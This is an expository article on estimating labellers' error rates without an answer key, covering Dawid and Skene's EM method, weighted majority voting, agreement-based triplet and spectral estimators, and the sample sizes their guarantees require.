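# Estimating annotators' error rates without ground truth when those rates change over time

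## Labelling by many people without an answer key

Estimating annotators' error rates without ground truth is a problem in statistics and machine learning. Several people sort the same items into categories, nobody has the correct answers, and an analyst has to use the labels alone to estimate how often each person is wrong. Common examples include radiologists reading scans when only a biopsy could confirm the diagnosis, and companies paying many people online to label texts and images for training software. Language models now do some of this labelling, and they also make mistakes.

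The problem of estimating people's error rates without an answer key arose in medicine, where clinicians judged patients. Dawid and Skene (1979) gave a solution in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, and much later work builds on it. Their method assumes that each person's error rate is constant. In practice, people tire, improve or meet unfamiliar material, so last month's labels can misrepresent their current error rates.

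### The basic model

An item is one thing to label, such as a scan or a sentence. Items arrive in order, numbered t = 1, 2, 3, …. In the simplest case there are two allowed labels, +1 and −1, which might stand for "malignant" and "benign". The correct label of item t is its ground truth, G(t), which is not available to the estimator. A labeller is a person or program that gives labels, and the n labellers are numbered by i.

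In *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification*, Bonald and Combes (2016) assume that each labeller answers a given item with probability α, the answer probability, and otherwise skips it. An answer from labeller i is wrong with probability p_i, the labeller's error rate. The output X_i(t) is therefore the true label G(t) with probability α(1 − p_i), −G(t) with probability αp_i, and 0 (no answer) with probability 1 − α. In their companion paper, *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016), they write the model in terms of reliability, θ_i = 1 − 2p_i, which is 1 for a perfect labeller, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong.

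The model also assumes that +1 and −1 are equally common among the true labels, and that labellers' errors are conditionally independent, meaning that once an item's true label is fixed, learning that one labeller got it wrong does not change the chance that another did. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, regard only the independence assumption as truly restrictive, since the balance of the two labels is easy to estimate from data. Independence is also false in general, as Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) concede in *Learning From Crowds*, which makes the same assumption. For example, nearly every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer, so their labels agree more on such cases than the model predicts.

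A single error rate per labeller is also a simplification. Many versions of the model give each labeller one rate for each true label, or a table of probabilities (a confusion matrix) when there are more than two labels. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, estimated such tables for five dentists looking for cavities on X-rays. Four were very good at recognising healthy teeth and worse at spotting decay; the fifth had the opposite pattern.

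None of this involves time. As the review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) spells out, the probabilities in the standard model do not depend on which item in the sequence is under consideration. To let them change, one writes p_i(t) for the error rate of labeller i at item t. Bonald and Combes then limit how fast it can move:

|p_i(t) − p_i(s)| ≤ σ|t − s| for all items s and t.

The parameter σ is the drift speed. With σ = 0.001, no error rate can change by more than 0.1 over a hundred items. Setting σ = 0 gives the fixed model.

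### The weighted majority vote

Anyone who knew the error rates could combine the labels on an item in the best possible way. Let x_i be the label from labeller i, or 0 if there is none. If the true label is +1, a labeller who answers does so with +1 with probability 1 − p_i and with −1 with probability p_i. If the true label is −1, the two probabilities swap. Conditional independence permits multiplying across labellers, and the factors involving α cancel, which leaves the likelihood ratio

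P(labels | G = +1) / P(labels | G = −1) = ∏ ((1 − p_i)/p_i)^(x_i).

Its logarithm is a sum:

Σ w_i x_i, where w_i = ln((1 − p_i)/p_i).

Since both answers were equally likely beforehand, +1 is the more probable truth exactly when this sum is positive. Picking the more probable label gives the fewest errors, so the best rule is a weighted vote, where labeller i's weight w_i is the log-odds of that labeller being right. If a share π of the items is truly +1, ln(π/(1 − π)) is added to the sum before checking its sign. The rule goes back to *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984).

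A labeller who guesses at random gets weight zero. One who is wrong nine times in ten gets the negative of the weight given to one who is right nine times in ten, because reversing their answers makes them just as useful. Shapley and Grofman also point out that a labeller's weight doesn't depend on anyone else's error rate, so the same weight can be used when the labeller joins another group.

Suppose three labellers, A, B and C, answer every item and have error rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. Their weights are ln 9 ≈ 2.20, ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 and 0.41. B and C have a combined weight of only 0.81, so they can never outvote A.

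| Who is wrong | Share of items | Plain majority | Weighted vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nobody | 32.4% | right | right |
| B alone or C alone | 43.2% | right | right |
| B and C | 14.4% | wrong | right |
| A alone | 3.6% | right | wrong |
| A and one other | 4.8% | wrong | wrong |
| all three | 1.6% | wrong | wrong |

The plain majority errs on 20.8% of items and the weighted vote on 10%. The weighted vote in effect ignores B and C here, but weak labellers can improve the result in other groups. Shapley and Grofman consider a group of five with error rates 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Either good member alone errs on 10% of questions, and a plain majority errs on 12.3%. The weighted vote errs on only 7.3%, because the three weak members break the tie when the two good ones disagree.

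Berend and Kontorovich proved that the error of the weighted vote is at most exp(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum of (½ − p_i)w_i over all labellers, and that the error can be small only if Φ is large. A labeller with error rate 0.1 adds 0.88 to Φ and one with error rate 0.4 adds 0.04, so by this measure the first contributes as much as about 22 of the second. Plain voting can still be very accurate if enough labellers are good. If ten of twenty labellers are perfect and the other ten guess, the majority vote is wrong only when all ten guessers are wrong and the coin toss that breaks the tie also picks the wrong label, which happens about once in 2,000 items.

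### How Dawid and Skene broke the circle

The weights require error rates, and measuring error rates requires the true labels that the vote is supposed to supply. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2009), in *Supervised Learning from Multiple Experts*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

Walter and Irwig warn against the temptation to treat one labeller as an infallible answer key, such as a senior clinician among junior students, because this biases everyone else's estimated error rate. If A from the example were the key, a perfect labeller would appear to be wrong on 10% of items.

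Using the majority vote as the answer key causes a different problem. A, whose true error rate is 0.1, disagrees with the majority on 18% of items, while B and C, whose true error rates are 0.4, each disagree with it on 24%. Treating these disagreement rates as error rates gives weights of 1.52 for A and 1.15 each for B and C. B and C can still outvote A when they agree, so the reweighted vote returns the same answers as the plain majority, and repeating the process changes nothing.

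Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximization (EM), a general technique for fitting models with unobserved quantities. Meng's *The EM algorithm and medical studies* credits a 1977 paper by Dempster and colleagues with defining and popularising the general form of EM, two years before Dawid and Skene used it. The method estimates a probability for each item's true label instead of fixing an answer key, and alternates between updating those probabilities and updating the error rates.

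Raykar and colleagues start the expectation-maximization algorithm from the votes. If two of three labellers chose +1, the item begins with a probability of two thirds that +1 is correct. The maximization step re-estimates how common each true label is and sets each labeller's error rate to the average probability that their labels were wrong. The expectation step then puts the new error rates into the likelihood ratio above and recomputes the probability for every item. The two steps alternate until the estimates stop changing. A round never lowers the likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the labels people gave. The procedure may stop at a local maximum, where small changes to the estimates cannot raise the likelihood but a larger change could, so it is sensible to run it from several starting points.

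For the three labellers in the example, with unlimited items, the estimated error rates are 0.28, 0.30 and 0.30 after the first round and 0.28, 0.32 and 0.32 after the second. The gap is small but it grows, and after about a dozen rounds the vote follows A even when the other two labellers both disagree with A. The estimates take hundreds of rounds to come close to the true rates of 0.1 and 0.4. Dawid and Skene described the algorithm as "slow but sure".

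Bonald and Combes compared EM with majority voting on six public data sets for which the true labels were available. EM reduced the share of wrong labels from 24% under majority voting to 10% on one set, from 14% to 6% on another and from 10% to 7% on a third. The two methods did equally well on the other three. Raykar and colleagues (in the 2009 paper) simulated five radiologists, two of them good and three not much better than chance, on 2,115 mammogram regions with biopsy results. They scored how well the estimated labels separated malignant from benign regions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Their algorithm scored 0.991 and majority voting 0.962. The test favoured the algorithm, because the simulated radiologists' errors followed its model by construction and it also used features of the images.

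Pullin and colleagues note that EM tends to produce error rates of exactly 0 or 1 when there is little data. A labeller with an estimated error rate of 0 gets infinite weight and overrules everyone else. The software by Pullin and colleagues avoids these extreme estimates with a mild prior assumption about how accurate people usually are.

The same paper describes the data in Dawid and Skene's original article. Five anaesthetists rated the pre-operative health of 45 patients on a four-point scale, working from a standard form. One of them went through the forms three times, several weeks apart. Neither the 1979 analysis nor the 2023 one modelled any change in that anaesthetist's ratings over those weeks.

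The method is still in everyday use, increasingly with programs as the labellers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it when several language models label the same items and each may have its own bias. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it to two language-model classifiers, whose disagreements a majority vote cannot settle, and started it from 400 human labels.

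### Three uses for an error rate

Labelling items requires less accurate estimates of error rates than other uses do. In the example, B and C would need error rates below 0.25 to jointly outvote A, so an analyst who knew A's error rate and estimated the other two anywhere between 0.25 and 0.5 would assign the same labels as one who knew all three. Because different weights can produce the same labels, the best weights are almost never unique, as Shapley and Grofman observe. Bonald and Combes proved a stronger result for their own estimator when error rates are fixed. After t items, its estimation error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t, so halving that error takes four times as many items. But however long the stream of items runs, the estimator makes only a finite number of labelling mistakes beyond those made by someone who knows every error rate exactly. In one of their simulations, with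 ten labellers and an average error rate of 0.31, it made fewer than two extra mistakes.

Ranking or paying labellers requires more precise estimates of their error rates than inferring the labels does. Bonald and Combes give rewarding good workers and finding "spammers", whose answers carry little information, as reasons for a platform to estimate reliability for its own sake. It is easy to tell a spammer with an error rate of 0.5 from a careful worker at 0.1, but hard to decide whether a worker at 0.10 deserves a bonus over one at 0.12, even though that difference may never affect a label. Even with a full answer key, an error rate of 0.1 estimated from a hundred items has a standard error of 0.03.

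Detecting a change in a labeller's error rate is even harder, because it means comparing two estimates, each based on only part of the record. Suppose someone's error rate rises from 0.10 to 0.15, and the analyst has a hundred items from before the change and a hundred from after, all with known answers. The rise is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Without known answers, the comparison is even noisier. Some changes also don't affect the final labels. For example, B's error rate could fall from 0.4 to 0.3 and the weighted vote would still follow A.

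EM, the standard solution, becomes unreliable when error rates change over time because it estimates a single rate from all of a labeller's work. After a change, that rate may fit neither the earlier work nor the current work. If A's error rate rose from 0.1 to 0.4 but A kept the old weight, the weighted vote would be wrong on 40% of items, compared with 35.2% for a plain majority of the three labellers.

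## What agreement between labellers reveals about their error rates

EM processes every stored label in each round. Other methods need only a short calculation to estimate error rates from counts of how often labellers agree with one another. An analyst can update these counts after each item and gradually reduce the weight of older items, which makes these methods attractive when error rates change.

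### The correlation between two labellers

Suppose labellers i and j have both labelled an item. Let V_i be +1 if labeller i got it right and −1 if not, so that the label X_i equals G × V_i. The product of the two labels is then

X_i X_j = G² V_i V_j = V_i V_j,

because G² = 1 whether the true label is +1 or −1. The unknown truth has dropped out. The product is +1 when the labels agree and −1 when they differ, so its average over many items is the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate. That average is the pair correlation, C_ij.

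V_i is +1 with probability 1 − p_i and −1 with probability p_i, so on average it equals 1 − 2p_i, which is the reliability θ_i. If the two labellers err independently, the average of V_i V_j is the product of the two averages:

C_ij = θ_i θ_j.

A third labeller, k, supplies two more equations of this kind. Multiplying C_ik by C_jk gives θ_i θ_j θ_k², and dividing by C_ij leaves the triplet formula that Bonald and Combes use in their companion paper:

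θ_k² = C_ik C_jk / C_ij.

Suppose three labellers have error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and therefore reliabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The analyst sees only how often each pair agrees.

| Pair | Agreement rate | Pair correlation | Product of reliabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.6 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 | 0.8 × 0.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.6 × 0.4 |

For labeller 1, the formula gives θ_1² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so the error rate is (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1. The same calculation gives 0.2 for labeller 2 and 0.3 for labeller 3. Labeller 1 has the lowest estimated error rate because labellers 2 and 3 both agree with labeller 1 more often than they agree with each other. These estimates rely on the labellers' errors being independent. If some labellers make the same mistakes, the formula underestimates their error rates.

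The derivation works even if one true label is more common than the other, but it assumes that each labeller has the same error rate on both labels. When that assumption is false, the formula can be badly wrong. Suppose 90% of scans are benign. Labellers 1 and 2 mark every scan benign without looking, while labeller 3 looks and errs on 10% of scans of either kind. Labellers 1 and 2 always agree, so C_12 = 1. Each of them agrees with labeller 3 on 82% of scans, so C_13 = C_23 = 0.64. The formula then gives labellers 1 and 2 an error rate of 0 and labeller 3 an error rate of 0.18.

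Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, avoid this by subtracting each labeller's average label before multiplying, which turns the correlation into a covariance. They proved that the covariance of labellers i and j is

(1 − b²)(2π_i − 1)(2π_j − 1).

Here b is the share of truly positive items minus the share of truly negative ones, and π_i is labeller i's balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive items and the accuracy on negative items. A labeller who marks everything benign has a balanced accuracy of ½ and so has zero covariance with everyone else. The drawback is that the analyst usually doesn't know the factor 1 − b². When 90% of scans are benign, this factor is 0.36 and the triplet formula gives 0.6 times the correct value of 2π_i − 1 for every labeller, which makes them all look worse than they are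 but keeps their ranking correct.

### What agreement leaves undetermined

The agreement between two labellers is not enough to determine their error rates. If their correlation is 0.48, their error rates could be 0.1 and 0.2, or 0 and 0.26, or 0.15 each. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), which describes a competition on judging how similar stories are, reports that two annotators agreed on 831 items and disagreed on 406, an agreement rate of 67%. It estimates that each annotator was 78% accurate, assuming that all annotators were equally good and all items equally hard, and allowing for a bias towards one answer position. The agreement rate would be the same if one annotator were always right and the other were right 67% of the time.

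A third labeller helps only if they do better or worse than chance. If labeller 3 guesses, C_13 and C_23 are both zero, and the formula for labeller 1 becomes zero divided by zero. Bonald and Combes give an extreme case in which one labeller is perfect and all the others guess. No pair then agrees more often than chance, so nobody can tell which labeller is perfect.

Each pair of the three labellers must also have labelled some of the same items. The analyst can then estimate another labeller's reliability from their correlation with just one of the three. Labeller 1's reliability is 0.8, so if the correlation between labellers 1 and 4 is 0.16, labeller 4's reliability is 0.16/0.8 = 0.2.

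Even with many labellers, agreement never determines the overall sign. Replacing every error rate p by 1 − p reverses the sign of every reliability and leaves every product of two reliabilities unchanged. Three people who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time agree exactly as often as three people who are wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. (In *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification*, Bonald and Combes print this symmetry as replacing p by 1 − 2p. That is a slip, since it would turn 0.1 into 0.8 instead of 0.9.)

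Every method therefore has to assume that labellers are mostly right, although the exact assumption varies. Bonald and Combes require the reliabilities to add up to more than zero, which means an average error rate below ½. Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most labellers beat chance. According to the review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, it is enough to know that one labeller beats chance, because the pair correlations then determine whether each of the others does. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, use models developed for analysing exams, which give each item a difficulty and each labeller an ability. These models have the same symmetry, which they handle by starting from the majority vote. They argue that a reversed solution is likely only if more than half of the labels are wrong, in which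 case the data would be of little use anyway.

With more than two labels, the review explains, three labellers are still enough if they label sufficiently many items together and their confusion matrices (tables of error probabilities) are invertible. The sign problem becomes a naming problem, since any reshuffling of the names of the true labels fits equally well. But estimating how often three people give each combination of labels takes many shared items. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) showed that counts for pairs of labellers can be enough and need fewer samples. The simplest condition for this, according to the review, is that every label has experts who almost always recognise it.

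### One agreement rate per labeller

For each labeller i, the agreement-based algorithm in Bonald and Combes's streaming paper keeps only a pooled agreement rate, a_i, which is the average of i's agreement rates with the other labellers. This avoids tracking every pair of labellers, of which there are 499,500 when there are a thousand labellers. In the example above, labeller 1 agrees with the others at rates of 74% and 66%, so a_1 = 70%. The other two pooled rates are 68% and 64%.

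Let S be the sum of all n reliabilities. Adding up the identity C_ij = θ_i θ_j over everyone except labeller i gives

(n − 1)(2a_i − 1) = θ_i (S − θ_i),

which is a quadratic equation in θ_i:

θ_i² − Sθ_i + (n − 1)(2a_i − 1) = 0.

Bonald and Combes write the same equation in terms of error rates and their mean. Given S, one can solve it separately for each labeller. The equation has two solutions that add up to S, and the algorithm takes the smaller one.

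S is unknown, but the reliabilities must add up to it, so we can search for the right value. In the example, S = 1.85 gives reliabilities of 0.69, 0.56 and 0.38, which add up to only 1.63, so 1.85 is too high. S = 1.79 gives 0.86, 0.61 and 0.40, which add up to 1.88, so 1.79 is too low. S = 1.8 gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1.8. Bonald and Combes proved that at most one value of S works, so the algorithm can find it by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. If no value works, the algorithm gives everyone an error rate of ½ and uses a plain majority vote.

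The smaller solution is correct as long as no labeller accounts for more than half of the total reliability. Bonald and Combes guarantee this by requiring the average error rate to be below ½ − 1/n. This is equivalent to S > 2, and since no reliability exceeds 1, no labeller can then account for half of the total. The limit is a lenient 0.4 for ten labellers, but only 1/6 for three. The example's average error rate of 0.2 breaks this condition, but the algorithm still recovers the right values from exact agreement rates because labeller 1's reliability of 0.8 is less than half of the total of 1.8.

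It fails for the earlier group of A, B and C, whose reliabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, because A holds two thirds of the total. No value of S solves the equations, and the algorithm returns the majority vote, which makes about twice as many mistakes as the best weighted vote. In a small group, the method can therefore fail when one labeller is far better than the rest, which is when weighting would help most.

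The advantage of pooling is that it needs little computation and memory. When a new item arrives, the algorithm can use the vote totals to work out how many others agree with each labeller, without comparing every pair of labels. If five people vote +1, +1, +1, −1 and −1, each of the first three agrees with two others, and each of the last two agrees with one. The memory needed grows in proportion to the number of labellers, n, and so does the work per item, apart from a logarithmic factor for the search. In general, the memory can't grow more slowly than this, because any method must store at least one number per labeller.

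The algorithm assumes everyone answers with the same known probability α, so it divides the count of agreements by the expected number of comparisons, not the actual number. Someone who answers half as often as expected and has a true agreement rate of 70% would therefore get a rate of 35%, like a person who is usually wrong. Dividing by the actual number of comparisons would avoid this.

### The most informative pair

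Bonald and Combes's companion paper takes the opposite approach and tracks every pair. Its algorithm, Triangular Estimation, works as follows.

1. For each pair of labellers, it counts the items both have labelled, and the agreements minus the disagreements on those items. Dividing the second count by the first gives the estimated pair correlation.
2. For each labeller k, it looks among all the other labellers for the pair whose correlation is furthest from zero. It puts this pair into the triplet formula and takes the square root, which gives the size of θ_k without its sign.
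3. For each labeller k, it adds θ_k² to the sum of k's correlations with everyone else. The result is an estimate of θ_k × S. Since S is positive by assumption, the result has the same sign as θ_k. The algorithm uses this sign only for the labeller whose result is furthest from zero.
4. Everyone else gets a sign from their correlation with that labeller. A positive correlation means the same sign and a negative one means the opposite sign.

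Suppose labeller 3 in the example had a reliability of −0.4, and so was wrong 70% of the time. The correlations would be 0.48 between labellers 1 and 2, −0.32 between 1 and 3, and −0.24 between 2 and 3. The second step gives sizes of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, as before. The third step gives 0.64 + 0.48 − 0.32 = 0.80 for labeller 1, 0.60 for labeller 2 and −0.40 for labeller 3. Labeller 1's result is the furthest from zero and is positive. Labeller 3 correlates negatively with labeller 1, so its reliability is negative.

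The second step looks for a strong correlation because the formula divides by it, and a small error in a small divisor can change the result a lot. In the original example, misjudging C_23 = 0.24 by 0.02 in either direction moves labeller 1's estimated error rate from 0.1 to about 0.08 or 0.12. For A, B and C, the correlation between B and C is only 0.04, and measuring it as 0.02 would give A an impossible reliability of 1.13. In a larger group, the algorithm could estimate A's reliability from a more strongly correlated pair.

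| | Agreement-based algorithm | Triangular Estimation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it stores | one rate per labeller | two counts per pair |
| Numbers stored for 1,000 labellers | 1,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Answer probability α | must be known | not needed |
| Condition on labellers | average error rate below ½ − 1/n | at least three not guessing, average error rate below ½ |
| A, B and C, from exact agreement rates | falls back on majority | correct |

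Any group that satisfies the first algorithm's condition also satisfies the second's, because reliabilities can add up to more than 2 only if at least three of them are positive.

Bonald and Combes tested Triangular Estimation on simulated labels, along with a version of EM that starts from a spectral method (described below) and runs for ten rounds. In one case where the signs are hard to find, two of fifty labellers were right 95% of the time, two were wrong 95% of the time, and the other 46 did barely better than guessing. Triangular Estimation mislabelled 19.2% of items, close to the 18.1% achieved with the true reliabilities, while EM mislabelled 40.4% and the majority vote 47.2%. EM did better when half of the labellers had a reliability of 0.3, the rest guessed, and there were only a thousand items. It mislabelled 22.8% of items, compared with 25.0% for Triangular Estimation. The difference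 was larger for the estimated reliabilities, where the worst estimate for any labeller was off by 0.04 on average with EM and by 0.13 with Triangular Estimation.

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) derived the same identity for weak supervision, where training data is made by having rules of thumb, existing models and crowd workers all vote on each item. Its method calculates a labeller's accuracy from every triplet and takes the mean or median, instead of picking the best pair. On tasks with a simple structure, this was on average 170 times faster than earlier weak-supervision methods, which fitted the accuracies by repeated small adjustments.

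### Spectral methods

Spectral methods use all the pairs at once. The pair correlations from the example fit into a square grid, with each labeller's squared reliability on the diagonal:

| | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Labeller 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labeller 1 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Labeller 2 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Labeller 3 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Every row is a multiple of (0.8, 0.6, 0.4), so the matrix has rank one. Its leading eigenvector, the direction in which it stretches vectors the most, is proportional to the reliabilities, and standard software can find it quickly. However, the diagonal entries θ_i² can't be measured by comparing labellers with themselves, because that always gives an agreement rate of 100%.

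Parisi and colleagues estimate the diagonal from the other entries. They take logarithms to turn each product θ_i θ_j into a sum, which gives one linear equation per pair of labellers, then find the values that best fit all the equations. With three labellers, this is equivalent to the triplet formula. With more, the estimates draw on every pair, so a single correlation that is off by chance can distort them less than in Triangular Estimation.

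Parisi and colleagues also use the eigenvector directly as voting weights, a rule they call the Spectral Meta-Learner. For labellers near chance, the ideal weight ln((1 − p)/p) is almost exactly 2θ, so weights proportional to θ do nearly as well. The approximation is poor for excellent labellers. If one person has an error rate of 0.01 and two others have 0.2, the best rule always follows the first and errs on 1% of items. With weights of 0.98, 0.6 and 0.6, the other two can outvote the first, and the error rises to 4.3%. Parisi and colleagues recommend their rule partly as a starting point for EM, and in their tests it worked better for this than the majority vote.

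The first spectral method for this problem came from content moderation. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2011), Ghosh, Kale and McAfee considered websites that have too many posts for a few trusted moderators to check and so must rely on ratings from viewers who may not be trustworthy. Each entry in their matrix is the number of people who gave two items the same label, and the leading eigenvector indicates the items' true labels. Dalvi and colleagues published a method in 2013 that, according to Bonald and Combes, uses the labeller-by-labeller matrix instead.

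Missing labels cause trouble for these early methods. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* notes that Ghosh and colleagues' method needs every labeller to label every item. The review reprints 2019 results on RTE, a data set in which 164 workers judged whether one sentence follows from another. Each worker labelled only a small part of the 800 items. Ghosh and colleagues' method was wrong on 49% of items, no better than guessing. Dalvi and colleagues' method was wrong on 9%, majority vote on 10% and EM on 7%.

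In principle, EM has an advantage because it uses the whole pattern of votes on each item, not only comparisons between pairs of labellers, but it has to keep all the labels. A method based on pairs can supply EM's starting point, and Bonald and Combes suggest using Triangular Estimation for this.

### Results on real labels

The 2016 comparison on six public data sets, already mentioned for its EM results, also included the agreement-based algorithm. Bonald and Combes reported these shares of wrong labels:

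| Data set | Items | Labellers | Majority | EM | Agreement-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird | 108 | 39 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Dog | 807 | 109 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Duchenne | 160 | 64 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| RTE | 800 | 164 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Temp | 462 | 76 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Web | 2,665 | 177 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The agreement-based algorithm roughly matched EM with much less computation, except on Bird. Bonald and Combes attribute this to Bird's small number of items. Another possible reason is that Dawid and Skene's version of EM gives each labeller a separate error rate for each true label, while the agreement-based algorithm gives each labeller only one.

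Triangular Estimation had more uneven results. Bonald and Combes tested it on the same collections after removing workers with fewer than ten labels. It was wrong on 3% of Web and 18% of Bird, clearly better than the majority vote. On RTE it was wrong on 38% of items, while the majority vote was wrong on 10%. Two RTE workers share about three items on average, so a pair can reach a correlation of 1 or −1 by chance, and a search for the strongest correlation will tend to pick such pairs. This can't be the whole explanation, because the average overlap in Web is about the same.

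In that test, one of the spectral algorithms by Dalvi and colleagues had an error of 0.89 on RTE. Flipping all of its labels would have reduced the error to 0.11, close to the majority vote's 0.10. The algorithm had probably separated the items quite well but chosen the wrong sign, which reversed nearly all of the labels.

In more recent benchmarks, weighting labellers still helps, though often only a little. In November 2026 Wullschleger and colleagues compared the majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method, their own exam-style models and several others on six data sets, using F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. On music clips sorted into ten genres, the majority vote scored 0.69, Dawid and Skene's method 0.77 and the best method 0.80. On RTE the three scores were 0.92, 0.93 and 0.93, and the gain over the majority vote was within the margin of error. The comparison included no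 triplet or spectral methods, so the 2016 and 2019 comparisons remain the more direct evidence about those.

Dawid and Skene's method even scored slightly below the majority vote on CIFAR10N, a set of images with ten possible labels (0.908 against 0.912). With ten labels, the method must estimate 90 probabilities for each labeller, and the labellers had given only about 200 labels each, which may explain the lower score. A much simpler rule in the benchmark, which weights labellers by how often they agree with the current consensus, nearly matched the best method on the music clips. On film reviews it scored 0.894, barely above the majority vote's 0.889, while Dawid and Skene's method reached 0.915.

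The advantage over the majority vote depends on how many bad labellers there are. Wullschleger and colleagues took a data set of animal pictures and replaced the labels of up to half of its annotators with random ones. The majority vote fell further behind as they replaced more annotators' labels.

The benefit of weighting annotators by reliability also depends on the number of votes per item. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators who sort products into categories, then trained two classifiers on the combined labels. With three votes per item, reliability weighting gave the same result as the majority vote in 29 of 30 comparisons. This is expected, since one annotator can overrule two who agree only if that annotator's weight exceeds the sum of theirs. With seven votes, reliability weighting beat the majority vote by 0.6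 F1 points on a 100-point scale. Labels from Dawid and Skene's method improved the better classifier by 1.2 to 1.8 points over the majority vote with three, five or seven votes.

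## How many shared tasks an estimate needs

The formulas that convert agreement rates into error rates are exact only when the agreement rates are exact, but an analyst has to estimate those rates from a sample. Two labellers with error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 agree on 74% of items in the long run, but they might agree on 72% or 76% of a particular thousand. The formulas carry this noise into the estimated error rates and usually magnify it.

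### From sampled agreement to true agreement

A concentration bound limits the probability that an average of random quantities lands far from its long-run value. It holds for every finite sample, not only for very large ones. The guarantees for agreement-based methods start from Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963. If S is a sum of independent quantities, and the i-th can vary only within an interval of width d_i, then

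P(|S − E[S]| ≥ u) ≤ 2 exp(−2u² / Σ d_i²).

To apply Hoeffding's inequality to two labellers, we score each shared item 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't, so the range of each score has width 1. With r shared items, the sampled agreement rate differs from the true one by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2rε²). For 1,000 items and a 5% risk of an error that large, ε is 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. Getting within one point at the same risk takes about 18,400 items.

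Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how much the scores actually vary, so its margins are conservative. The usual normal approximation gives a margin of 2.7 points instead of 4.3 for a pair that agrees on 74% of items, and 0.6 points for a pair that agrees on 99%. According to Bentkus (2004), *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, nobody improved on Hoeffding's bounds until 1995.

An estimator needs every pair's agreement at once. The simplest way to cover them all is to divide the permitted risk δ equally among the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. All the pair correlations are then within

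√(2 ln(n(n − 1)/δ) / r)

of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the part of the bound in Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*, that remains when nothing drifts. With a thousand items and δ = 0.05, it comes to 0.098 for three labellers and only 0.18 for a thousand labellers, because n sits inside a logarithm.

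### From agreement to error rates

The second step depends on the labellers, because the triplet formula is most sensitive to errors in the agreement rates of weakly correlated pairs. A small error in the agreement rate of a pair with correlation C changes labeller 1's estimated error rate by θ_1/(2C) times that error. For error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, this factor is between 0.8 and 1.7, depending on the pair. For the earlier group A, B and C, with error rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, an error in the agreement rate between B and C changes A's estimated error rate by ten times as much.

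Small divisors cause the same problem in other settings. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested a classical correction for the errors a language model makes when it grades answers. The correction divides by the sum of the judge's accuracies on good and bad answers, minus one. When both accuracies were 0.6, the divisor was 0.2 and the confidence intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of the best alternatives.

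### A guarantee for pooled agreement rates

For their streaming algorithm, which stores one pooled agreement rate per labeller, Bonald and Combes proved that

P(some estimated error rate is off by at least ε) ≤ 2n exp(−γ³α⁴tε²/8)

for any ε up to 1/20. Here n is the number of labellers, t the number of items so far, and α the probability that a labeller answers an item. The remaining symbol, γ, measures how easy the group is to estimate. The algorithm gets each reliability from a quadratic equation, and when the two solutions are close together, a small change in the agreement rate moves them a lot. In terms of the reliabilities,

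γ = ((S − 2θ_max)/n)²,

where S is their sum and θ_max the largest of them. It approaches 1 for a large group of excellent labellers and 0 when one labeller holds half of the total reliability.

The proof has the same two steps as the one above. Hoeffding's inequality shows that all the pooled rates are within e of their true values, except with probability at most 2n exp(−2e²α⁴t). If they are, and e is small enough, the estimated error rates are within 4e/γ^(3/2) of the true ones. Setting this bound equal to ε gives the theorem.

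The factor α⁴ means that halving the answer probability α multiplies the required number of items by 16. Bonald and Combes suspect this is too pessimistic, since the error in their simulations depended on α only about linearly. In that case, halving α would require four times as many items.

The theorem doesn't cover three labellers with error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, because their average is above 1/6, the limit for three labellers. It covers nine labellers, three at each of these rates, for whom γ is 0.18. If they all label every item, the theorem requires 3.3 million items to guarantee with 95% probability that all nine estimates are within 0.05 of the true error rates. For nine perfect labellers it still requires 85,000 items, although perfect labellers always agree and the algorithm would estimate their error rates correctly from the first item.

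### What no estimator can avoid

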